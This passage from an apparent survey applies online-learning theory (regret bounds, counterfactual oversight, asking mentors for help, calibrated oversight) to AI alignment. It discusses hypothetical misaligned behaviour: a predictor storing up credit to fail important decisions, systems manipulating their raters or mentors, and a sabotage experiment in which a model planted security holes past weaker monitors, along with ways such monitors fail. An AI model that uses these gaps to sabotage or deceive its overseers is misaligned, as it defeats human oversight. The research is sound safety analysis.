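The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals the bound given earlier, √(T ln N / 2). For 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the bound is about 186 units of loss, or less than 0.02 per round. With a million strategies, the bound rises only to about 263.

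The number of strategies matters so little because Hedge learns how all of them would have done. Christiano notes that when a learner sees only the result of its own action, regret typically grows in proportion to the size of the class. If only one of 1,000 actions gives a reward, for example, the learner may have to try hundreds before finding it.

He also distinguishes two guarantees for a system that people score. Under the first, the system does well by whatever scoring rule people use, and it treats that rule as fixed. Under the second, it also accounts for how its actions will change the rule. Christiano thinks the first is easier to obtain and more useful for safety. Under the second, a system is rewarded for influencing the people who score it.

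Neither guarantee covers questions whose answers nobody can ever score. Like the reporter in the diamond example, a predictor trained on questions with known answers may have learned to give the answer its developer would give rather than the correct one. Christiano doubts that anyone can state a property of the predictor that rules this out without making unappealing assumptions.

### How a predictor can save up mistakes

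Christiano's main objection to his own definition is that a predictor can meet it and still fail whenever it matters. Suppose the predictor is very good at guessing some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it guesses the detail correctly, it earns a point, and it can later spend the point on a wrong answer to an important question. Over 10,000 predictions, the mistakes might look like this:

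| Type of prediction | Number | Best human strategy | Predictor | Human who consults the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial detail | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Important decision | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Everything else | 7,900 | 790 | 790 | 790 |
| Total mistakes | 10,000 | 1,795 | 890 | 795 |

The predictor makes about half as many mistakes as the best human strategy, so it counts as superhuman, but it gets every important decision wrong.

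Christiano finds this behaviour very unnatural and proposes to exclude it by adding simple modifications of the predictor to the comparison class. These include everything a person could do with the predictor's help. The last column shows one example, a person who uses the predictor for trivial details and ignores it for important decisions. The predictor makes 95 more mistakes than this person, so the points it earned no longer offset its mistakes.

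He calls this approach "unsatisfying" but doesn't explain why. The example suggests one reason: the predictor still passes the test after getting all 100 important decisions wrong. If the class contains 1,000 modifications, a bound like Hedge's allows 186 more mistakes than the best of them, and the predictor has made only 95 more. The repair stops a predictor from offsetting failures with successes elsewhere, but any regret bound allows some errors and doesn't determine which decisions they affect.

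### Counterfactual oversight

A regret bound applies only when somebody eventually supplies the right answers, and people can't review every decision a busy system makes. Christiano's solution in *Human in counterfactual loop* is counterfactual oversight. Whenever the system needs guidance, it predicts what a person would tell it and acts on that prediction. With a small probability, say 0.001%, a person then reviews the case, perhaps for hours, and the system learns from the answer.

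Cases are chosen for review at random, after the system has made its decision. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave well only in those. Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that this formally guarantees no noticeable difference between training data and the data the system receives in use. He expected methods that needed fewer resources to be good enough in most cases, but he wanted to know that a nearly perfect one existed. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, recommended a $50,000 grant for the project.

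Random reviews extend a regret bound to decisions that nobody checks. If people review a random 1% of a million decisions, Hedge's bound is about 186 for the 10,000 they review. Because the sample is random, the expected regret over all million decisions is at most 100 times that, about 18,600, or an average of less than 0.02 per decision.

If people review 0.001% of decisions, 10,000 reviews correspond to a billion decisions, and the regret bound permits a regret of about 18.6 million. If ten of those decisions are disastrous, the chance that a person reviews any of them is about one in 10,000, and the review may come too late to prevent harm.

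The reviewer's answer also has to be independent of the system's prediction. If investors trust a system that predicts a fall in a company's share price, they may sell and make the prediction come true. The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* recommends hiding the prediction in the reviewed cases until the right answer is known. A commenter replied that this might not work if several groups ran such systems, because hiding one system's prediction leaves the others visible. The post also warns that training may produce a model with some goal other than accurate prediction, a problem that random reviews don't solve.

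### Whether training can use up the permitted errors

A reader of Christiano's research agenda asked in the comments whether a developer could use up the permitted errors before deployment. Suppose Hedge's bound holds after every round and regret has reached the limit of 186 after 10,000 rounds. The limit after 10,100 rounds is less than one unit higher, so the system can do only slightly worse than the best strategy over the next hundred rounds, even if the data change completely.

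Christiano agreed with the reasoning but called the plan "extremely infeasible", because a developer would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make. The reader replied that the bound is then of little use for any particular decision. For example, if the bound is 186 and regret has only reached 50, the next 136 answers could all be wrong without exceeding the bound.

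Christiano accepted this too, but he only needed good performance on average. He wanted to use the bound for a system that tests whether another model is safe on all inputs. If this tester fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, but the other model isn't necessarily dangerous on 10% of its inputs. If a developer also repeats a test more times than the bound allows the tester to fail, at least one good result is guaranteed. The argument still requires the comparison class to contain a strategy that is good at testing.

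The reader then asked about mistakes that might first appear after deployment, when AI systems may act much faster than people can correct them. Christiano agreed that this could happen and said the same was true of any machine-learning system. He put the chance at over 50% that, if iterated amplification works at all, people's part in the training could be reduced to small questions or eliminated.

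Christiano also said he didn't need a provable bound on how long learning would take, because developers could check in practice whether it was working. This surprised the reader, who had taken the discussion of guarantees literally. Christiano was using the regret bound mainly as a model of what good learning algorithms achieve, and had no theorem showing that neural networks achieve it.

### Decisions with low stakes

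In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano restricts the use of regret bounds to settings that suit them. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can retrain a misbehaving system before it does serious harm. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, k the number of decisions before the system can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times

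ρk√T.

If T quadruples, the permitted loss doubles, so the permitted loss per decision halves. A system that can cause a catastrophe in one step has a huge ρ, which makes the bound useless.

The standard training method for neural networks, stochastic gradient descent, satisfies such a bound if the loss function is convex, so that it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them as long as an aligned model is about as easy to find by training as an unaligned one. He says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this, and that he would change his mind if new evidence contradicted it.

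Harm can accumulate even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world in which every big change has to happen in thousands of small steps. AI systems could ruin it gradually if people didn't understand what the steps were for. The loss in the regret bound therefore has to be defined by an objective that captures what people care about, and he considers finding that objective the main difficulty.

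The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on this restriction. The paper outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe to deploy, and the argument relies on continued training to keep the error rate steady after deployment. The paper limits the argument to low-stakes contexts, and irreversible errors require other methods. It suggests that an early, closely guarded system doing alignment research might count as a low-stakes context, and that developers could apply something like online training to proposed actions before the system carries them out.

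### Competitive analysis with untrusted predictions

The competitive ratio, the other performance measure from online algorithms, has influenced alignment much less than regret has, although the word "competitive" is common in the alignment literature. Christiano usually uses it to mean that a safe method is efficient and capable enough to rival unaligned AI. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, likewise judges proposals by their "training competitiveness" and "performance competitiveness", neither of which is a worst-case ratio.

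Some recent work on competitive ratios does deal with a situation like that of a developer who gets advice from an AI system. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) give the skier from the earlier example a prediction of how long the season will last, but no information about how reliable it is. If she trusts a prediction of fewer than ten days, she keeps renting however long the season lasts, so there is no limit to what she might pay.

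Their algorithm uses the prediction more cautiously. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller number means more trust. If skis cost b and the prediction is at least b days, she buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, rounding up in both cases. An algorithm's consistency is its worst ratio when the prediction is right, and its robustness is its worst ratio when the prediction may be wrong. For b = 10, the results are:

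| λ | Purchase if the prediction is long | Purchase if the prediction is short | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | day 1 | day 100 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.2 | day 2 | day 50 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | day 5 | day 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | day 8 | day 13 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | day 10 | day 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The last row shows the rule that ignores the prediction. In general, consistency is at most 1 + λ and robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. Choosing the purchase day at random improves both bounds. For λ = 0.5 and skis that cost much more to buy than to rent, they fall from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.54.

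*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies predictions that give a probability for each possible length of season. It measures the extra cost in money instead of as a ratio, and proves that any algorithm whose extra cost is at most of order √b when the prediction is right can have an extra cost of order b log b when it is wrong. So no algorithm can take full advantage of good predictions and also give the best protection against bad ones, at least when the quality of the prediction is unknown.

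Nobody seems to have applied these algorithms to alignment yet. The closest work is probably *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which looks for a lottery (a random choice among options) that every member of a group would accept. Its algorithms can ask fewer questions by using predictions about which members are hardest to satisfy. It mentions "governance and safety evaluation pipelines" as a possible source of such predictions, for example from records of which checks have blocked systems before, but only as motivation, and it doesn't test the method there. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field up to September 2026, examines what has been established about predictions from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems.

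The idea would carry over most easily to tasks with a safe fallback and a cost that people can measure. The skier has both, because she can always ignore the prediction and she knows what renting and buying cost. A developer who asks an AI system for a research plan may have neither.

### Calibrated collective oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a safe fallback exists and use online feedback to decide how often an AI agent must take it. The agent gives each possible action a a usefulness score U(a). Several weaker overseers also score each action, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from the ones they give the fallback action a₀:

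Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |qₙ(a) − qₙ(a₀)|.

The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ controls how cautious the system is. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the failure rate the developer is willing to accept. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a failure (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel one failure.

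The proof is short. If λ is above some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always takes the fallback, which causes no loss. This keeps λ from rising more than one step above λ̄. Since every failure pushes λ up, the limit on λ also limits the number of failures. Starting from λ₀, the average loss over T actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

With λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the second term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.11 after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. Unlike a regret bound, which only limits the distance from the best available strategy, it limits the failure rate itself. This is possible because the fallback is assumed to be safe.

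Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with high, medium and low effort, and the low-effort solution was the fallback. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security hole in the high-effort solution. Ten overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each solution and four random files from the project.

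| Setting | Selected solutions with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates stay close to or below their targets, as the theorem predicts. But meeting the targets is only weak evidence that the overseers recognise sabotage well, because even poor overseers can meet a target if the system takes the fallback often enough. The share of problems solved is more informative, and it is only slightly higher than with the fallback alone. With a target of 5%, the system solved seven more problems than the fallback and let through 15 solutions with planted holes.

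The results were better in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and five specialised copies of Haiku acted as overseers. With a target violation rate of 15%, the rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, about the same as without oversight (54.0). With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2%, and the reward fell to 39.5. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the second term of the bound to disappear at such a strict target.

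The theorem also requires the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. If they all give a sabotaged solution the same score as the fallback, its penalty is zero, so no value of λ will block it.

In the software test, the researchers knew which solutions they had sabotaged, so λ was always updated with correct feedback. In ordinary use, an undiscovered flaw would count as a safe action and make the system less cautious. Overman and Bayati prove that delays and random errors in the feedback do limited damage, but random errors are much easier to handle than dishonest feedback. They also say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. If one failure in a million actions could be fatal, a target of 5% offers no protection, and λ rises only after the failure.

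## Learning agents that ask for help before irreversible actions

A safeguard that gets stricter after each failure doesn't help against a failure that can happen only once. Christiano avoids this problem by restricting his regret bounds to low-stakes decisions. Other researchers have looked for regret bounds that hold in worlds with traps, which are states or actions that cause irreversible harm. Their learning agents can ask a person for help.

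### Why trial and error fails

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with what is essentially a machine with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 every time the agent presses it. The other permanently breaks the machine, so the agent gets no further reward. The agent knows this but can't tell which button is which before pressing one.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 presses and starts with button A with probability p. If A is fatal, the agent's expected loss is at least 1,000p, and if B is fatal, it is at least 1,000(1 − p). At least one of these losses is 500 or more. With T presses the worst case is at least T/2, so the average regret per press doesn't shrink as T grows. Leaving the machine alone doesn't help, because the agent then earns nothing.

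Hedge can't solve this problem, and the kind of regret it minimizes would understate the loss, because it compares strategies only on the situations the learner actually met. Once the machine breaks, every strategy earns nothing, so the agent's regret would be 1 even though it has lost 1,000.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and many algorithms have it occasionally take a random action to explore. If the agent explores on 1% of its presses and half of those hit the fatal button, the machine has a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000 presses. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the world resets after each attempt. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game, but not for surgery or controlling a spacecraft.

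### Delegating to an adviser

In a model by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser. The adviser's action takes effect as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees what the adviser did. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take the best action with a probability above some small number ε, but it doesn't otherwise have to be good at the task.

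The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes both how the world responds to actions and how the adviser chooses them. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
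3. It updates the probabilities after each observation and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The two-button example has two hypotheses. Suppose the agent draws the one in which A is safe. The other hypothesis is still possible, and under it the adviser would never press A, so the agent delegates. The adviser presses A, which rules out the other hypothesis. After this one request for help, the agent can press A by itself.

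The agent can also outperform its adviser. Suppose another safe button pays 0.5, and the adviser presses it 90% of the time and the best button 10% of the time. The adviser earns an average of 0.55 per press. It takes an average of ten presses for the adviser to reveal that the best button is safe, and after that the agent can earn 1 per press.

Kosoy measures regret as a fraction of the highest possible reward. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so it plans roughly h = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If h is large enough, then under every hypothesis

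regret ≤ C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) / h)^(1/4).

A is the number of possible actions, t reflects how bad a non-fatal mistake can be, and C is a constant whose size the theorem doesn't specify. Regret therefore goes to zero as the agent plans further ahead. The number of delegations grows only as h^(1/4), so an agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead needs about ten times as much help.

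The factor N⁶ is a serious drawback. If C is about 1, the bound is useless until h exceeds N⁶, which is a million steps for ten hypotheses and 10¹⁸ for a thousand. At one action per second, 10¹⁸ steps take about 32 billion years. Kosoy's bound on the average regret over all the hypotheses is N times smaller, and by the same rough calculation it becomes useful after about N² steps, or a million for a thousand hypotheses. But a thousand hypotheses is very few for an agent in the real world.

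### Copying a mentor

Unlike Kosoy's agent, which pursues a reward, the agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) only tries to do what its mentor would do. In the paper's setting, the world never resets, and both the world and the mentor may behave randomly and change over time.

The imitator has a list of models of the mentor, which may be infinite, and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the mentor act. It takes seriously only the leading models. A model belongs to this group if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. Suppose there are two leading models of a driver:

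| | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, so it asks the mentor to act with the remaining probability of 0.3. It would never ask if the leading models all assigned the same probabilities. If even one of them gave an action zero probability, the imitator would not take that action on its own.

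Let w be the probability that the imitator gives the true model at the start. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among the leading ones. While it does, the imitator can't take an action on its own more often than the mentor would. If qₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and A again the number of actions, the expected sum of all the cubes qₜ³ is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

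The probability of asking must therefore go to zero, although the total number of questions can grow without limit. For example, if qₜ = 1/√t, the imitator asks about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million, but the sum of qₜ³ stays below 3.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom wants a particular mix of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. Clients quit if it becomes clear that their recommendations don't follow that mix. The imitator considered about half a million models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation on about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

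This is far better than the theorem guarantees. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴, and with equal starting probabilities for all the models, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though the sum could not have exceeded 32,768 because no qₜ can exceed 1.

Another theorem bounds the probability of disasters. If something would be very unlikely with the mentor in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the true model stays among the leading ones. Safety requires this kind of guarantee, but the bound is again weak. With two models of equal starting probability, two actions, 100 steps and α = 0.05, the bound on the disaster's probability falls below 1 only if the mentor would cause the disaster with probability less than about 10⁻⁹²⁰. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend badly on w and don't know whether better ones are possible.

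### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Tracking the probabilities of many hypotheses takes a lot of computing. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of how similar two situations are.

In the setting Plaut and colleagues study, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all T steps. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent that is safe with probability 99.9% at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's, and they want this difference to go to zero as T grows. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never finds out how risky its actions were.

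They first prove that this is impossible in general for an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help to find it in another. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where the risk is 1 in 20,000.

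An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns about no more than a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it should take about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, whereas a mentor who knows the safe actions is certain to avoid it.

The positive result assumes that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a class simple enough to learn by standard online methods. It also assumes "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

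The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar situations. Hedge chooses among the rules the mentor might be following, and learns from the mentor's answers to questions the agent asks at random times. Whenever Hedge proposes an action, the agent checks whether the mentor chose the same action in a similar earlier situation. This check uses only the answers the agent got by asking about unfamiliar situations. If it finds no match, the agent asks the mentor again.

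Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the check limits how dangerous each departure can be. For example, if the agent departs 1,000 times and each departure carries a risk of at most one in 100,000, the departures add at most 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

If n numbers describe each situation, the total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table illustrates these rates, leaving out constants and logarithms.

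| Numbers describing a situation | Regret after a million steps | Share of steps with a question | Steps until regret reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% | 10⁴⁰² |

The guarantee is useful when one or two numbers describe each situation, but with a hundred, which is still very few for a camera image or a page of text, the agent may ask for help with almost everything and still be unsafe. Real situations might have a simpler description than the raw data, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find one.

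In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. They take an algorithm that sees the right answer after every step and adapt it to see answers only when it asks. They then add the check for unfamiliar situations, which keeps the agent away from catastrophes. Finally, they prove that any agent with this kind of safety guarantee also earns nearly as much as its mentor.

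The last step is possible because the agent never observes the risks. Its behaviour therefore meets the safety bound for every definition of catastrophe that the assumptions allow. Plaut and colleagues can pick a definition based on the probabilities of reaching particular states to bound how much the agent loses by ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone.

They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high rewards while becoming self-sufficient in a world with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. But the bounds get much worse as n grows, and the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance.

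### Regret bounds as a definition of a good agent

Kosoy's work on traps is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a wider programme that uses regret bounds to define a good agent. An agent learns a class of environments if its regret grows more slowly than its planning horizon in every environment of the class. No agent can learn the class of the two button machines on its own, but some agent can if it has an adviser. Researchers can therefore use the definition to identify which extra assumptions an agent needs.

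It doesn't guarantee that anyone could build the agent. UK AISI asks for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets a computer find both the best plan and its regret in polynomial time. The institute wants proofs that apply to systems running on real hardware rather than to idealised learners.

The programme also has to handle agents whose hypotheses are all at least slightly wrong, because the world is far more complicated than any agent inside it. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time. If the agent starts with even odds on the two and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, it will favour the 30% hypothesis by about 800,000 to 1 and confidently make bad bets on tails.

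Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to leave some probabilities unspecified. For example, a commuter can take a train that is on time 80% of the time, or a car that is on time between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on traffic that nobody can model. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst and gives the car a value of 0.5, rather than inventing a probability for each kind of traffic. It chooses the train, which has a value of 0.8.

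*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for hypotheses that assign each action a set of possible probability distributions. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the set, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. Regret is the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees minus the reward the agent earns.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each describes only part of the world. If the hypothesis that the car is on time at least 90% of the time is also true, a low-regret agent has to achieve about 0.9 rather than 0.8. It therefore takes advantage of conditions that are better than the worst case.

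The bounds depend on a quantity that measures how well the agent can either earn nearly the guaranteed reward or learn something that separates the hypotheses. The agent also needs good predictions, which it makes using a method modeled on a prediction market. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already given upper and lower regret bounds for simpler choices of this kind.

In one application, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Up to logarithmic factors, Appel and Kosoy's bound is H√(S³AT), while the best earlier one was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). For a million episodes of ten steps with ten states and four actions, these are about 0.6 million and 3.4 million. But the new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

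In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The work is experimental rather than theoretical, and the agent handles only small problems in which the world has no changing state.

The implementation includes the infra-Bayesian rule for learning from observations. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds if a street is open and otherwise has to choose a detour. One model gives a 90% chance that the street is closed, and another gives 10%. The robot finds the street closed. Detour X works 60% of the time under the first model and 20% under the second, while detour Y works 40% of the time under both.

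Looking only at what can still happen, the worst case is 20% for X and 40% for Y, so Y seems better. But before setting out, the robot would have planned to use X:

| Plan | Success under the first model | Success under the second model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X if the street is closed | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Y if the street is closed | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 | 0.46 |

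The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the value of the open street as a constant even after the robot finds the street closed, so the robot sticks to its plan and takes X.

Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than conventional learners in an environment with this kind of open-ended uncertainty. It also made the better choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the reward depends on an earlier prediction of the agent's choice. These are sensible first tests of the mathematics, but they provide little evidence about whether the approach would work in a complicated environment.

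### Whether the mentor is safe and available

All three ways of asking for help depend on a good mentor. Kosoy's condition is the strictest, because the adviser must have no chance of taking a fatal action. People make mistakes, so a realistic model of a person would give every action some tiny probability. Every action would then pass the agent's check, and the agent would never ask for help. A practical version would need a threshold for how likely the adviser must be to take an action, and the 2019 theorem doesn't provide one.

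The imitator handles this better. If all its leading models give a fatal mistake a probability of one in 100,000, it makes that mistake no more often than that. Plaut and colleagues also allow the mentor to make mistakes, because they compare the agent only with the mentor. They suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

The mentor also has to answer in time. The examples in these papers include a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in a self-driving car. In the mathematical model, nothing happens until the mentor answers, but a real driver may have less than a second to take over. A situation that is unfamiliar to the agent may also be unfamiliar to the mentor, who is then more likely to be wrong.

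An agent could instead decline the task. UK AISI asks whether agents could decline unsafe or uncertain tasks while keeping regret bounded and still letting the overseer learn as much as possible. But declining is safe only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for an agent driving a car on a motorway.

### Whether the agent could influence the mentor

None of the theorems covers an agent that changes what its mentor would say. Kosoy's adviser follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's rule is fixed. For their results about disasters, Cohen and colleagues assume that the mentor and the world respond the same way whether the mentor or the imitator took an action.

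We could include the adviser's beliefs in Kosoy's description of the world and treat any state in which somebody has deceived the adviser as a trap. The adviser would then have to avoid every action that leads to such a state, including actions that affect their judgement without their noticing. This is a lot to ask of a person who works with a very persuasive AI system. The imitator should have less reason to manipulate anyone because it pursues no reward, but that holds only if training produces an agent that only imitates.

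### Whether the agent can tell when it needs help

An agent asks for help only if it recognises that it is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help when its leading models make different predictions. If the true model isn't among the models it considers and the leading ones all make the same mistake, the imitator won't ask. The researchers concede that it is often unrealistic to assume the true model is included, and hope that a close approximation would be enough.

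Plaut and colleagues rely on the measure of similarity instead. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two spots would have to count as very different under the measure. The agent only needs to recognise unfamiliar situations, without a full description of what makes situations alike, but the researchers admit that even this is far from trivial.

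Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are meant to remove the need for an exactly true model, but Appel and Kosoy's theorems don't cover traps. Each hypothesis guarantees the same reward in every round, whatever the agent has done before, and in the application to reinforcement learning the world restarts after each episode. Kosoy's delegation theorem allows traps but requires one of a finite list of hypotheses to be exactly right. Nobody seems to have proved a theorem yet that allows traps without requiring an exactly true hypothesis, which would be much closer to the situation of a real AI system.

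Larger experiments are also missing. The main tests so far are the travel agency and the small problems studied by Aryal and colleagues, and there appear to be none with a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues review practical studies in which an imitator asks for help when it is uncertain. In one, by Menda and colleagues (2019), the imitator deferred to the demonstrator when several trained copies of it disagreed, which made it more robust. But all of these studies used environments that restart, so a fatal mistake ended only one attempt.

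## Learning from human raters who lie or disagree

The agents that ask for help all depend on a trustworthy mentor. Most developers of AI systems instead collect judgements from large numbers of people they hardly know. Some of these people may lie, and honest people often disagree.

In his doctoral research at Berkeley, Christiano combined ideas from all three fields to study the problem of lying. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a system that helps honest users of an online service decide what to trust, even if most of the other users are malicious. His thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), extends the approach to other learning problems. His guarantees are regret bounds, as in online algorithms. The attackers may know everything about the system and work together, as in cryptography, and people may profit from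 what they report, as in game theory.

### Honest users among many liars

Suppose an online marketplace learns to recommend merchants who get good reviews, and a bad merchant buys hundreds of fake ones. The algorithm starts to recommend him, which is a success judged by reviews but harms the honest customers.

In Christiano's model, one user comes to the marketplace in each round. The algorithm knows which account is active but not whether its owner is honest. It recommends a merchant, and the user then reports a loss. Because a liar can report any loss at all, Christiano counts only the losses of a group H of honest users:

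regret of H = (total loss of the users in H) − (their total loss under the best single policy for them).

A policy is a rule for choosing merchants. The guarantee limits this regret for every possible group H at once, so the algorithm does not need to identify who is honest. H could also be a group of people with similar tastes, so groups with opposite tastes would each get good recommendations.

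In the simplest setting, manipulative users add roughly √(kα) to the regret per user, where α is their share of all users and k is the number of decisions per user. If a tenth of users are manipulative, the added regret is about 0.1 per decision after ten decisions and 0.01 after a thousand, ignoring constants. The bound is weak for people who use the service only once or twice. It improves if the service knows who is friends with whom, because α then becomes the share of honest users' friends who are manipulative. That share is usually much smaller, since creating fake accounts is easier than befriending honest users.

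Suppose there are 1,000 policies and 100 users. If the honest users were known, the algorithm could run Hedge on their reports alone. Since they aren't, it could make a copy of each policy for every possible group of honest users, and let each copy take part only when a member of its group is active. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ groups, a bound like Hedge's over 10,000 rounds would rise only from 186 to about 617, but no computer could keep track of so many copies.

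Christiano replaces the copies with one table per policy. The table has a row and a column for each user, and each entry behaves like the probability that two users belong to the same group. A second learning algorithm adjusts the table so that the policy takes part in the rounds where it does better than the others. The policy "avoid this merchant" does well with honest customers and badly with fake accounts, so the algorithm gradually excludes it from rounds in which a fake account is active, and the false reports no longer count against it.

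In the version of the method where users choose what to interact with, the time per decision grows faster than the square of the number of users, so a service with a million users would need over a trillion operations per decision. The bound limits the damage per malicious user, so enough of them could still do a lot of harm. Christiano suggests charging an entry fee and sharing it among the users, but leaves the details open.

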